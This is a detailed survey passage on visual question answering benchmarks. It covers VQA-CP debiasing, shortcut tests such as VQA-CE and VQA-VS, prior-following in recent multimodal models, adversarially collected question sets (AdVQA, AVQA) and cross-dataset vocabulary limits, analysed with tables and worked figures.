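| Method | Held-out "other", before and after (%) | Test "other", before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Actively seeking | 45.46 → 46.79 | 31.09 → 34.25 |
| Gradient supervision | 54.74 → 56.10 | 43.33 → 44.70 |
| Unshuffling | 54.74 → 53.98 | 43.33 → 48.06 |
| Random-image regularizer, λ = 4 | 59.14 → 56.89 | 45.96 → 47.95 |

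The first two rows are the best evidence of a real improvement, because accuracy rose on both sets. "Unshuffling" gained most on the test set and lost less than a point on the held-out questions. All three of these methods come from Teney's own earlier work, and their gains are small compared with the double-digit improvements in overall accuracy that other papers reported.

The overall score is a poor measure of progress on "other" questions. A simple classifier can predict with more than 99% accuracy whether a question's answer will be yes/no, a number or something else. One could therefore use reversed guessing for yes/no and number questions and the λ = 4 model for the rest. Given the shares above, this would score about 58%, close to the 58.95% of CSS, a leading method from 2020.

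Later methods followed the same pattern. *Check It Again* (Si, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reached 66.73% with a system that selects up to 20 candidate answers, combines each with the question, and then uses the pretrained LXMERT model to judge how well the image supports the result. LXMERT alone scored 46.23%. The new system raised yes/no accuracy from 42.84% to 86.00% and number accuracy from 18.91% to 62.34%, but it raised accuracy on "other" questions only from 55.51% to 57.84%. The improvement on "other" questions accounts for about 1.3 of the 20.5 points gained overall.

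Si and colleagues also treated a small gap between VQA v2 and VQA-CP scores as a sign of robustness. By that measure, CSS was the best method in their comparison, with a gap of 0.96 points. But its VQA v2 accuracy was 59.91%, compared with 63.48% for plain UpDn, so the gap was small partly because CSS did worse on ordinary data.

### VQA-CE: shortcuts that combine image and question

Debiasing methods might still help against the shortcuts that occur naturally in VQA v2. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Beyond Question-Based Biases* with VQA-CE (VQA-CounterExamples). They kept the ordinary VQA v2 training set, searched it for simple rules that predict the answer, and collected validation questions for which those rules fail.

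To find the rules, they reduced each training example to a list of the words in its question, the objects a detector found in the photograph, and the answer. A data-mining program looked for combinations that often occur together. One rule is that if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the photograph contains a racket, the answer is "tennis". This rule was right for 98.05% of the 667 training examples it matched, but it fails for "What sport field is in the background?", asked about a picture with a racket and a soccer field.

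The team kept rules that matched about eight or more training examples and were right at least 30% of the time. This left about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which combine words and objects. VQA-CP changes only the link between question type and answer, so it cannot test most of these shortcuts separately.

Of the 214,354 validation questions, 147,681 have at least one matching rule that gives the right answer. The counterexamples are the 63,298 questions for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. The remaining 3,375 match no rule.

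| Method, all with UpDn | VQA-CP v2 test (%) | VQA v2 validation (%) | VQA-CE counterexamples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 39.74 | 63.52 | 33.91 |
| RUBi | 44.23 | 61.88 | 32.25 |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 52.05 | 61.15 | 34.26 |
| Learned-Mixin+H with CSS | 58.95 | 53.55 | 34.36 |
| Random-image regularizer | 55.37 | 63.34 | 34.41 |
| LfF | 39.49 | 63.57 | 34.27 |

Debiasing methods that had gained up to 19 points on VQA-CP gained at most half a point on the counterexamples, a difference that could be due to chance. LfF, a general method not designed for VQA-CP, did about as well on the counterexamples despite gaining nothing on VQA-CP. Pretraining helped more than debiasing, with ViLBERT reaching 39.24% on the counterexamples.

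The comparison is somewhat unfair to the debiasing methods because most of them target shortcuts from the question alone, and VQA v2 has weaker answer priors for them to remove. The results show that the methods do little about shortcuts that combine image and question, but the methods may still reduce reliance on question priors.

Shortcuts explain only part of UpDn's low score of 33.91%. The counterexamples contain fewer yes/no questions, which are easier to get right by chance, and unusual questions may be harder for any model.

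### VQA-VS: nine shortcuts and a validation set

*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* introduced VQA-VS in 2022 to test several shortcuts separately and to correct the faults Teney and colleagues had found. Its lead author, Qingyi Si, had also led the work on the 66.73% system. VQA-VS merges the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and randomly assigns 70% to training, 5% to validation and 25% to an in-distribution test. The training data keep their natural answer frequencies, and researchers use the in-distribution validation set to choose their models.

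Nine OOD test sets come from the 25%, one for each shortcut. Each shortcut uses the question type, a keyword, a pair of keywords, an object, a pair of objects, or a combination such as question type and object. The method chooses a question's keyword by comparing how often each word appears alongside the answer to how often it would by chance. In "What color is the banana?", it chooses "banana".

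The method then groups the questions by shortcut and looks for groups with uneven answers. Suppose 100 "what sport" questions have the answers "tennis" 62 times, "baseball" 32 times, "soccer" 4 times and "golf" twice. The entropy is about 63% of what an even spread would give, below the limit of 90%, so the group counts as uneven. An answer is rare if its count is less than 1.2 times the average, which is 30 here. The soccer and golf questions therefore go into the OOD test set. Unlike in VQA-CP, their answers are also rare in training, so reversing the training frequencies is no longer a good strategy.

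| Model | VQA-CP v2 (%) | VQA-VS, question type (%) | VQA-VS, mean of nine sets (%) | VQA-VS, in-distribution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 41.57 | 32.43 | 46.80 | 65.20 |
| UpDn with Learned-Mixin+H | 52.01 | 33.36 | 45.85 | 56.89 |
| UpDn with SSL | 57.59 | 31.41 | 45.62 | 64.81 |
| UpDn with LPF, weaker setting | 52.07 | 29.92 | 45.03 | 62.73 |
| UpDn with LPF, stronger setting | 55.67 | 28.51 | 43.31 | 54.72 |
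| LXMERT | 47.19 | 36.46 | 53.70 | 72.21 |

The question-type column tests the same shortcut as VQA-CP, so it is the fairest test of these methods. Learned-Mixin+H gained 0.93 points there, compared with more than 10 on VQA-CP, and lost over 8 points in-distribution. SSL and LPF did worse than plain UpDn. LPF reduces the influence of common answers during training, and its stronger setting scored higher on VQA-CP but lower on VQA-VS. LXMERT, without any debiasing, scored best everywhere except on VQA-CP.

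Whether SSL beat UpDn depended on the validation data. Averaged over the nine sets, SSL scored 0.24 points above UpDn when the researchers selected both models on the OOD test sets, and 1.18 points below when they used the in-distribution validation set.

The nine test sets overlap, so they are not independent tests. For example, 79% of the questions in the question-type set are also in the object set. The researchers left out methods that add large amounts of training data, such as MUTANT and CSS, because these change the training distribution. Their results therefore do not apply to data augmentation in general. Kil and colleagues reported that their copied questions improved accuracy on both VQA-CP and VQA v2, and reversing the priors could not explain gains on both.

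### Answer priors in current models

Today's multimodal language models learn their priors mostly from pretraining on text and images. A split like VQA-CP cannot control those priors, so researchers have recently altered the test images instead. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row or column to game boards, then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

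The team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered images. On the altered images and some related puzzles, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched those the team had predicted from common knowledge or familiar patterns. The average includes optical illusions, where guessing gets about half right. On the five tasks that altered familiar objects, accuracy averaged about 9%, and for animal legs it was 2.12%. GPT-5 and Grok-4 behaved similarly.

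The models were using the images, since they had to recognize a chicken before they could assume it had two legs. This shortcut is closer to the racket-and-tennis shortcut in VQA-CE than to the question-type priors of VQA-CP. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of answers giving the expected count fell to 35.12%. The remaining 27% of answers were wrong in some other way, so poor counting also contributes to the errors.

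Poor visual perception is a less likely cause of the models' errors on the legs, because a simple classifier trained on features from their image-processing components detected the extra leg with 95.26% accuracy. People do better than the models but also make mistakes, scoring between about 45% and 96% under time limits.

Results vary a lot by subject. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) edited images in five areas. GPT-5 was right on 15.1% of the edited counting images and followed the prior on 84.5%, but it was right on 85.1% of the industrial images.

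All these tests rely on a fixed assumption about what a model expects to see. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that the models they compared agreed on the expected answer less than 80% of the time, and that models could answer over 15% of the questions in earlier benchmarks correctly without the image. For their own test, ViSiP-Bench, they therefore ask each model the questions without the images first, discard those it gets right, and measure how often it repeats its original answers when given the images. The 4,500 images show rare but possible scenes, and each question has four answer choices.

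| Model | Kept its no-image answer (%) | Correct with the image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.01 | 69.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.64 | 68.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.44 | 65.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.03 | 54.86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63.18 | 28.84 |

GPT-5.5 was wrong on 30.06% of these questions, and about 87% of those errors were the same answer it gave without the image. If its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong choices, only a third would match that answer. The problem therefore persists in 2026, though the strongest of the 24 models now follow the image in most conflicts.

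In Ma and colleagues' overall results, larger models mostly rely less on priors, although they conclude that scale does not reduce this reliance. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the share of repeated answers falls steadily from 63.18% for the smallest model to 37.03% for the largest, and most other families show a similar decline. Their conclusion fits better for certain categories of question, where they found no consistent advantage for larger models.

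Priors also affect ordinary questions about unaltered images. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored between 49% and 60% without seeing the image and between 57% and 94% with it. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the no-image accuracy comes from lucky guesses. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote different questions about the same 540 images. All eleven models did worse on questions written from the image alone, whose wording contains fewer clues to the answer. Those questions may also be harder to answer from the image.

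Telling a model to concentrate on the image helps little. On ViSiP-Bench, this instruction reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's share of repeated answers from 42.67% to 40.60%, while asking the model to reason step by step raised the share to 47.71%. Fine-tuning helps more. Ma and colleagues lowered the share to 35.09% by training the model on sentences describing exceptions to its strongest priors. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) also found that fine-tuning made models better at following either the image or their prior knowledge, as instructed.

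The gain on ViSiP-Bench should be confirmed on other tests, for the same reason as the gains on VQA-CP. Ma and colleagues kept the training sentences separate from the test items, but Claude Opus 4.7 generated both the sentences and the scenarios the test is based on, apparently from the same list of common expectations.

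## AdVQA (2021): questions written to defeat a model

VQA-CP v2, VizWiz and OK-VQA each differ from VQA v2 in a way their builders knew in advance. For AdVQA, Sheng and colleagues let crowdworkers determine the difference by asking anything about a COCO photograph, as long as one of the best VQA models of the time answered wrongly. By 2021 such models were close to human accuracy on VQA v2, but people who tried them could still easily find questions the models got wrong.

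Three datasets have nearly the same name. AdVQA is short for Adversarial VQA. *Adversarial VQA* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2021) introduced a separate dataset with the same full name, usually shortened to AVQA. The two teams worked at the same time but used different photographs and models. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) introduced ADVQA, in capitals, a set of trivia questions without images, collected to test language models.

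### Collecting the questions

The team used Dynabench, a web platform on which people try to find examples that a model gets wrong but another person would get right. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues had built it for language tasks (*Dynabench*, 2021). The AdVQA interface used MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA Challenge.

A worker on Mechanical Turk saw a photograph, typed a question and immediately got the model's answer. If the answer was right, the worker tried again, and could stop after ten questions. Workers first had to pass a quiz, and they earned a bonus for each model error that others confirmed.

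Two other workers looked at the image, the question and the model's answer to confirm each error, and a third broke any tie. They also judged whether the question was valid, that is, whether the image was both necessary and sufficient to answer it. "What is the capital of USA?" is invalid because it needs no image, and "What is the person doing?" is invalid if the image shows several people doing different things. Ten more workers then answered each remaining question, as for VQA v2, but they could also mark it "unanswerable".

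| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Asked | 208,932 |
| The worker judged the model's answer wrong | 85,537 (40.94%) |
| Other workers confirmed the error | 75,571 (36.17%) |
| Released | 46,807 |

The released questions are a random sample of the confirmed ones, with 10,000 for validation and 36,807 for testing. There is no training set, so researchers train on VQA v2.

AdVQA has two sets of published scores. The preprint of June 2021 describes a smaller version of the dataset with 28,522 questions, on which Sheng and colleagues report 10.33% for the model in the loop and 91.18% for humans. The other models also scored lower on that version than on the final one, mostly by two to five points. The published paper uses the larger dataset and reports the scores below, though its supplement still contains some of the old ones.

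| System | VQA v2 (%) | AdVQA test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80.78 | 89.01 |
| MoViE+MCAN, the model in the loop | 73.58 | 13.89 |
| MoViE+MCAN, retrained | 69.81 | 30.02 |
| UNITER-Large | 73.58 | 29.66 |
| VILLA-Base | 71.17 | 27.55 |
| VisualBERT | 70.40 | 31.96 |
| M4C, which can read text in images | 67.66 | 36.57 |
| ViLBERT | 59.45 | 32.01 |
| BERT, given only the question | 43.59 | 30.24 |
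| ResNet-152, given only the image | 26.66 | 20.59 |
| Most common answer per answer type | – | 31.86 |

Humans did better on AdVQA than on VQA v2, so vague questions cannot be the main reason for the models' low scores. The validation step had removed many of the vague ones.

### Why the model in the loop had to fail

Every AdVQA question is one that MoViE+MCAN got wrong, so that model's score on AdVQA was bound to be close to zero, however good the model was. A model that answered 99% of the workers' questions correctly would also fail a test made only of the 1% it missed. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out that one could build such a test for any model that ever makes a mistake.

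The score is 13.89% rather than zero because soft accuracy gives partial credit. When asked how many people were in a room, five annotators wrote "6", three wrote "7", and the other two wrote "5" and "8". A model that answers "7" gets 0.9, even if the validators counted six people and marked the answer wrong. On a subset of questions where all ten annotators agreed, the model's accuracy was below 0.2%.

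To see how much of the difficulty was specific to this model, the team retrained the same architecture with other random seeds, which change details such as the network's starting values. The retrained copies averaged 30.02%, more than twice the original's score, even though they scored almost four points lower on VQA v2, so many of the original's errors were evidently specific to its training run.

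Sheng and colleagues suggest that the workers may have adapted to the particular model they faced. That may be true, but the gap would appear even if the workers had asked questions at random, because the filter removes every question the original answered correctly but can keep questions the copies answer correctly. Another explanation the researchers offer is that they chose the best checkpoint (saved version from training) of every other model by its score on the AdVQA validation set, which they could not do for the model in the loop. This probably helped the copies somewhat and may explain why they did worse on VQA v2, but 16 points would be a lot to gain from picking a checkpoint.

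The filter also lowers the copies' score, because they make many of the same errors as the original. The collection figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Workers judged the original wrong on 40.94% of all the questions they asked, and so right, or at least not clearly wrong, on 59%. The copies would presumably have done about as well on that full pool, since nobody was trying to fool them in particular. They scored 30% on the released questions, about half as much. If this is right, the workers' effort to ask difficult questions lowered accuracy from about 70% to about 60%, and discarding the questions that the original answered correctly lowered it from 60% to 30%. Only the rough proportions are meaningful, because the estimate mixes the workers' right-or-wrong judgments with soft accuracy.

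The error rate of 36.17% is therefore more informative about MoViE+MCAN than its score of 13.89%, though the error rate still depends on how skilled and persistent the workers were. Adversarial NLI, a text project that collected data in the same kind of way, had a confirmed error rate of only 9.52%, which suggests that VQA models were much easier to fool than NLI models.

### Comparison with a fixed answer for each type

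A rule that answers "no" to every yes/no question, "2" to every number question and "unanswerable" to everything else scores 31.86%. Not counting the model in the loop, seven of the twelve models that received both image and question scored lower.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models because "unanswerable" was not in their answer vocabulary, so they could not get the roughly 3.6 points that the rule gets from that answer. Without those points, the rule would score about 28%, and only UNITER-Base and VILLA-Base would score below it. The rule also needs the answer type as input, though a model can usually infer that from the question.

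Even so, the models did remarkably badly on yes/no questions:

| System | Yes/no (%) | Number (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer per type | 65.87 | 35.55 | 8.83 |
| BERT, given only the question | 67.25 | 30.27 | 14.39 |
| MoViE+MCAN, retrained | 50.42 | 34.53 | 19.26 |
| VisualBERT | 56.77 | 37.06 | 21.23 |
| M4C | 64.66 | 38.01 | 21.62 |

Keeping only the questions that fooled a model can also produce this pattern. When the right answer is "no" and a model gets it wrong, it has nearly always answered "yes". Since "no" is right about two thirds of the time, the original model must have mostly answered "yes" on the questions that fooled it. Other models trained on the same data probably share this tendency. BERT, which gets no image as input, answered "no" to 66.6% of the yes/no questions, compared with 54.1% for VisualBERT. BERT's advantage therefore comes from guessing the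 more common answer more often.

AdVQA therefore changes the answer priors, as VQA-CP v2 does, but unintentionally. The new priors result from one model's mistakes, and they help any model that happens to answer "no" often. Sheng and colleagues also fine-tuned VisualBERT on the AdVQA validation questions, which raised its test score from 31.96% to 39.49%. Some of that gain may come from learning the new priors, since 10,000 examples are few for teaching a model to count or read.

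### What the workers asked about

Number questions are nearly three times as common in AdVQA as in VQA v2, and 27.92% of the validation questions begin with "How many". Counting was an easy way to fool the model in the loop, even though one of its two parts, MoViE, was designed with counting in mind.

Questions about written text are also common. For one photograph, the VQA v2 question is how many cats there are, while the AdVQA question is what brand the television is. An automatic text reader found the answer written in the image for 11.1% of the validation questions. Sheng and colleagues examined 50 questions by hand and judged that 16 required reading or understanding text, 17 required working out positions, and five required outside knowledge. Only one required counting, which seems low given the share of "how many" questions, so the sample may not be typical.

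M4C, the only tested model that can read text in images, had the highest score, and the team thinks this ability is probably why. The scores by answer type only weakly support this explanation. M4C was less than half a point ahead of VisualBERT on "other" questions, which include most of those answered with text from the image, and almost eight points ahead on yes/no questions.

AdVQA's answers are more varied than those in VQA v2, and 52.6% of its distinct answers never occur in the VQA v2 training data. Most of these apply to only one question each. A standard VQA v2 vocabulary still covers 87.2% of the validation questions, so a classifier's fixed list of answers explains little of the low accuracy.

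The change in answer types could matter more, because number questions are hard and yes/no questions are easy. To estimate its effect, one can weight a model's VQA v2 accuracy on each type by that type's share of AdVQA. The example uses the accuracies of Teney and colleagues' UpDn baseline.

| Answer type | UpDn on VQA v2 (%) | Share of VQA v2 validation (%) | Share of AdVQA validation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
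| Yes/no | 77.66 | 37.70 | 24.58 |
| Number | 36.85 | 11.48 | 32.44 |
| Other | 52.41 | 50.82 | 42.98 |
| Weighted average | | 60.1 | 53.6 |

For AdVQA, the calculation is

0.2458 × 77.66 + 0.3244 × 36.85 + 0.4298 × 52.41 ≈ 53.6.

The new mix of question types alone would lower UpDn's accuracy by about 6.5 points. This figure is only an illustration, since the team did not run UpDn on AdVQA. Most of the models they did run lost between 27 and 44 points, so most of the loss must come from harder questions within each type.

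### AVQA: three models, three rounds

Li and colleagues designed AVQA so that its questions would depend less on a single model. For each question, the interface randomly picked LXMERT, UNITER-Base or UNITER-Large. They also used photographs from outside COCO, because VQA models had usually been trained on COCO images.

Workers wrote the questions in three rounds, as in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). After each round, the team retrained the models on data that included the new questions, and the workers tried to fool them again. Photographs in the first two rounds came from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images. The third round added pictures from Reddit users and stills from films.

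| | AdVQA | AVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 208,932 | 243,000 |
| Confirmed error rate | 36.17% | 38.1% |
| Models attacked | One | Three, retrained after each round |
| Photographs | COCO | Web images, Reddit posts and film stills |
| Training questions | None | About 142,000 |
| Test questions | 36,807 | 26,400 |
| Estimated human accuracy | 89.01% | 78.15% |

Retraining did not make the models harder to fool. The confirmed error rate rose from 35.2% in the first round to 49.0% in the second, then fell to 34.4% in the third, when the photographs changed. Li and colleagues suspect that the workers learned the models' weak points faster than retraining corrected them. In samples of 300 questions per round, the share that required counting rose from 23.3% to 35.3%.

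The scores are even lower than on AdVQA. In the table, "before" means training on ordinary VQA data, and "after" means training on that data plus the AVQA training questions from all three rounds.

| Model | Attacked? | VQA v2, before (%) | AVQA test, before (%) | AVQA test, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | No | 67.60 | 19.71 | 22.78 |
| ClipBERT | No | 69.08 | 21.16 | 24.35 |
| LXMERT | Yes | 72.31 | 19.31 | 24.13 |
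| UNITER-Base | Yes | 72.70 | 18.81 | 24.10 |
| UNITER-Large | Yes | 73.82 | 20.55 | 24.78 |

UpDn and ClipBERT scored about as low as the attacked models, although no worker had tried to fool them. Li and colleagues conclude that the workers had found weaknesses common to VQA models in general. This result is better evidence of shared weaknesses than AdVQA provides, because UpDn is an older design without the other models' pretraining.

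The attacked models may still face a small penalty on AVQA. ClipBERT was almost four points behind UNITER-Base on VQA v2 but two points ahead on AVQA. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that VQA v2 is a poor guide to robustness. Alternatively, UNITER-Base may have lost points because some questions were included only after it had failed them. Any such penalty should be much smaller than the one in AdVQA, since each AVQA question had to fool just one of three models.

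UpDn was run on AVQA, so the reweighting estimate can be compared with a real score. Of the AVQA questions, 11.40% are yes/no questions, 28.90% are number questions and 47.75% are "other". The remaining 11.95% have no answer in the VQA v2 vocabulary, so a classifier gets nothing for them. With the same accuracies as before, UpDn should score

0.1140 × 77.66 + 0.2890 × 36.85 + 0.4775 × 52.41 ≈ 44.5.

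UpDn actually scored 19.71% on AdVQA, about 25 points below the estimate. The new mix and the missing answers together account for about 16 points of the drop from 60%, and the rest comes from harder questions, unfamiliar photographs and selection. Li and colleagues' copy of UpDn also scored higher on VQA v2 than the one used in the estimate, so that remainder is probably larger than 25 points.

Changed answer priors do not seem to be the main problem. The random-image regularizer, which raises scores on VQA-CP v2, slightly lowered UpDn's score on AVQA, from 23.91% to 23.79%. Images helped the models surprisingly little. UNITER-Base, trained on AVQA alone, scored about 25% with the images and between 20% and 23% without them.

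### Whether adversarial questions measure general weakness

Supporters of adversarial collection argue that ordinary benchmarks soon become less useful because, as Kiela and colleagues point out, models quickly reach high scores on them but still fail on simple examples. When people write questions to defeat a model, researchers can keep replacing that model with a better one, which makes the benchmark what Nie and colleagues call a "moving target". People also think of questions that no rule would generate. Li and colleagues tried three programs that reword existing questions to fool a model, and found that the new wording often changed the correct answer or no longer matched the image.

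AdVQA and AVQA both add some evidence that the weaknesses are general. All the models that Sheng and colleagues tested did badly on AdVQA, including those with very different designs, and UpDn did badly on AVQA even though the questions were not written to defeat it. Counting and reading text are also useful skills, and VizWiz users often need text read to them.

Bowman and Dahl accept that ordinary benchmarks have these problems but argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. One of their objections is that this method rewards models for being different from the one used to collect the examples, even if they are no better.

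For example, suppose workers ask 1,000 questions and the model in the loop gets 640 right, so the test consists of the other 360. Model B answers 200 of those 360 correctly but gets 200 of the 640 wrong. Model C answers only 100 of the 360 correctly but gets all 640 right.

| Model | Correct out of all 1,000 | Correct out of the 360 in the test |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | 640 (64%) | 0 (0%) |
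| B | 640 (64%) | 200 (56%) |
| C | 740 (74%) | 100 (28%) |

Model C is the best, but B scores twice as high on the test because B's new mistakes are on questions that the filter removed. This happened with the retrained copies of MoViE+MCAN, which were worse than the original on VQA v2 but scored 16 points higher on AdVQA.

Bowman and Dahl also object that filtering removes questions that test what the model in the loop already does well. If that model can always recognize a dog, the test will contain few questions that depend only on recognizing dogs, so it may not reveal that a later model has lost this ability. Sheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues seem to have seen this danger, since both teams advise researchers to report VQA v2 scores alongside the adversarial ones.

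Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested some of these concerns on language tasks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter the easy examples out of four existing datasets. Stronger filtering models left harder examples, and nearly all models did worse on them. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

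The filtering also changed the ranking. Almost every model dropped several places when a version of itself had done the filtering, except for the very weakest, which were already near the bottom. The order of the other models also varied with the model used for filtering, partly because the scores end up so close together that a few questions can change the order.

UNITER-Large leads ViLBERT by 14 points on VQA v2 but trails it by more than two on AdVQA. The ranking also differs between the two versions of AdVQA. Among models that cannot read text, VisualBERT came first in the preprint and UniT in the published paper. If more workers asking the same kind of questions can change which model comes first, a lead of a point or two on AdVQA is weak evidence that one model is better.

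Phang and colleagues also found that filtering favors examples on which human annotators disagree, so the labels may be least reliable where models differ most. This seems to be less of a problem for AdVQA, because other workers had to confirm each error and judge each question valid. At least three annotators gave the same answer for 97.8% of the AdVQA questions, compared with 93.4% for VQA v2. Annotators still partly disagree on some questions, such as the one about people in a room.

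Phang and colleagues looked at two datasets for which people had written adversarial questions from scratch, as with AdVQA, and saw similar but weaker signs of a penalty for the attacked model. They had too few datasets of this kind to draw firm conclusions. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the attacked model to measure a dataset's difficulty. By that advice, AdVQA's difficulty should be judged by the other models' scores of 28% to 37%, not the attacked model's 13.89%.

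The evidence that training on adversarial questions helps is mixed. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions about texts either with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on varied datasets from other sources.

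In Li and colleagues' tests, adding AVQA to the training data improved UNITER-Base by about a point on several other robustness benchmarks without lowering its VQA v2 accuracy. But they did not compare this with adding the same number of ordinary questions, so the gain may come only from having more data. Those benchmarks were also built from VQA v2, which makes them closer to the original training data than many of the datasets Kaushik and colleagues considered.

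Bowman and Dahl think adversarial questioning is better used in occasional competitions, where people try to fool several systems and researchers compare how hard each one is to fool. People then look for each system's own faults, and nobody has to reuse questions that one system failed. The confirmed error rates from AdVQA and AVQA also measure how hard a system is to fool, but they can't be compared with each other because the workers, photographs and rules were different.

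### What happens as models improve

AdVQA records the mistakes of a model that won a competition in 2020, and later models may not make them. Sung and colleagues measured how quickly adversarial questions go out of date, using four sets of text questions and ten language models. They estimated the skill of each person and model from their answers, along with the difficulty of each question. Their score for a question is

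AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ),

where μ is how much likelier a skilled person is than a skilled model to answer correctly, δ is how much experts disagree, and κ is how well the question separates strong from weak participants. A positive score means that the question is still harder for models than for people.

TrickMe had the highest AdvScore of the four sets against 2020 models but lost much of it by 2024. Bamboogle and FM2 have had negative scores since 2022, meaning models do better on them than people. Sung and colleagues' own ADVQA declined least, but it was the newest set, and the team had rewarded its writers for questions with a high AdvScore.

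The same calculation for AdVQA would need new human and model answers to each question. In 2021, humans scored 89.01% and the best tested model scored 36.57%. VinVL-Large, one of the strongest VQA models of that year, reached 37.12% on the preprint's validation questions, about half its VQA v2 score. Researchers have since tested newer pretrained models on AdVQA, including Google's PaliGemma.

AdVQA is a somewhat different test for a new model than it was for models in 2021. Its questions were selected because MoViE+MCAN got them wrong, and this selection lowers a new model's score less when the two models have less in common. AdVQA then becomes more like an ordinary set of hard questions about counting, reading and small details. A high score would mean that the new model has overcome many of the weaknesses of 2020 models, but it would reveal little about the new model's own weaknesses,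 which researchers can find only by letting people question that model directly.

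## Cross-dataset tests (2022 to 2023): answer vocabulary, scoring and model failure

A model trained on VQA v2 may do badly on another dataset because it misinterpreted the image or the question, because the right answer was missing from its answer vocabulary, or because the scoring rule rejected a correct answer for its wording. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal and colleagues tried to find out how much each cause contributes to the drop in out-of-distribution (OOD) performance.

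They trained models on one dataset and tested them on others without adaptation. Their four main datasets were VQA v2, VizWiz, GQA and Visual Genome. A program generated GQA's questions from templates, and many of them combine several conditions. Visual Genome has questions about a whole photograph or a region of it, but no yes/no questions. GQA and Visual Genome accept only one answer per question.

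The team used two models, ViLBERT (2019) and ALBEF (2021), each in a classification and a generative version. They trained each version with and without pretraining on millions of captioned images. With four training sets and four test sets, this makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 experiments.

The table gives the accuracy of the generative ALBEF after pretraining on 14 million images.

| Tested on | Trained on VQA v2 (%) | Trained on GQA (%) | Trained on Visual Genome (%) | Trained on VizWiz (%) |
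|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 72.09 | 50.33 | 33.39 | 34.44 |
| GQA | 50.10 | 64.24 | 23.64 | 22.80 |
| Visual Genome | 39.20 | 22.79 | 44.55 | 9.13 |
| VizWiz | 19.81 | 12.50 | 12.25 | 47.14 |

The test sets differ in difficulty and scoring, so scores can be compared fairly only within a row. In every row, the model trained on the same dataset scores highest, and the others trail it by 5 to 41 points. Models trained on VQA v2 transfer best to the other three datasets. Its size can't be the reason, because GQA and Visual Genome each have about twice as many training questions. Agrawal and colleagues suspect VQA v2 is the most diverse of the four.

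### The vocabulary ceiling

To measure how much a fixed vocabulary limits a classifier's accuracy, Agrawal and colleagues calculated the accuracy it would have if it always picked the best answer in its vocabulary. Suppose five annotators call the object in a photograph "hand lotion", three call it "lotion" and two call it "bottle". If the vocabulary contains only "bottle", the best possible score is 0.6. If it includes "hand lotion", the best possible score is 1. The average of these best scores over a test set is the classifier's ceiling on that set.

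| Tested on | Ceiling with VQA v2 answers (%) | With GQA answers (%) | With Visual Genome answers (%) | With VizWiz answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 92.9 | 73.5 | 52.7 | 79.4 |
| GQA | 96.7 | 99.9 | 62.4 | 82.5 |
| Visual Genome | 65.1 | 44.8 | 74.2 | 40.9 |
| VizWiz | 43.6 | 36.6 | 32.3 | 86.2 |

A model cannot score 100% even when its answer list comes from the dataset it is tested on. On VQA v2, annotators sometimes disagree so much that no answer earns full credit, and in Visual Genome, about a quarter of the questions have answers too rare to make the list.

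On VizWiz, a perfect classifier could score 86.2% if it chose from VizWiz's own answer list, but only 43.6% if it chose from VQA v2's. Much of this gap probably comes from the word "unanswerable", the correct answer to about 32% of the validation questions. VQA v2's list apparently lacks the word, since the maximum score with GQA's list, where the word has no use, is only seven points lower. The missing word could account for up to 32 of the 43 points, and the rest must come from other missing answers, such as product names.

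But vocabulary is only part of the problem. Every classifier in the study scored at least 21.5 points below its ceiling. The VQA v2 answers cover GQA almost completely, yet ALBEF scored 14 points lower on GQA after training on VQA v2 than after training on GQA.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only questions whose answers appear in the answer lists of both training sets. They included the generative models, which have no fixed list but seldom write an answer that was rare in training. The table shows how far the generative ALBEF falls behind a copy trained on the test dataset.

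| Trained on | Tested on | Drop, all questions (points) | Drop, shared answers only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | Visual Genome | 5.35 | 5.38 |
| VQA v2 | GQA | 14.14 | 14.09 |
| VQA v2 | VizWiz | 27.33 | 23.89 |
| GQA | VQA v2 | 21.76 | 15.10 |
| Visual Genome | VQA v2 | 38.70 | 9.56 |
| VizWiz | VQA v2 | 37.65 | 35.01 |

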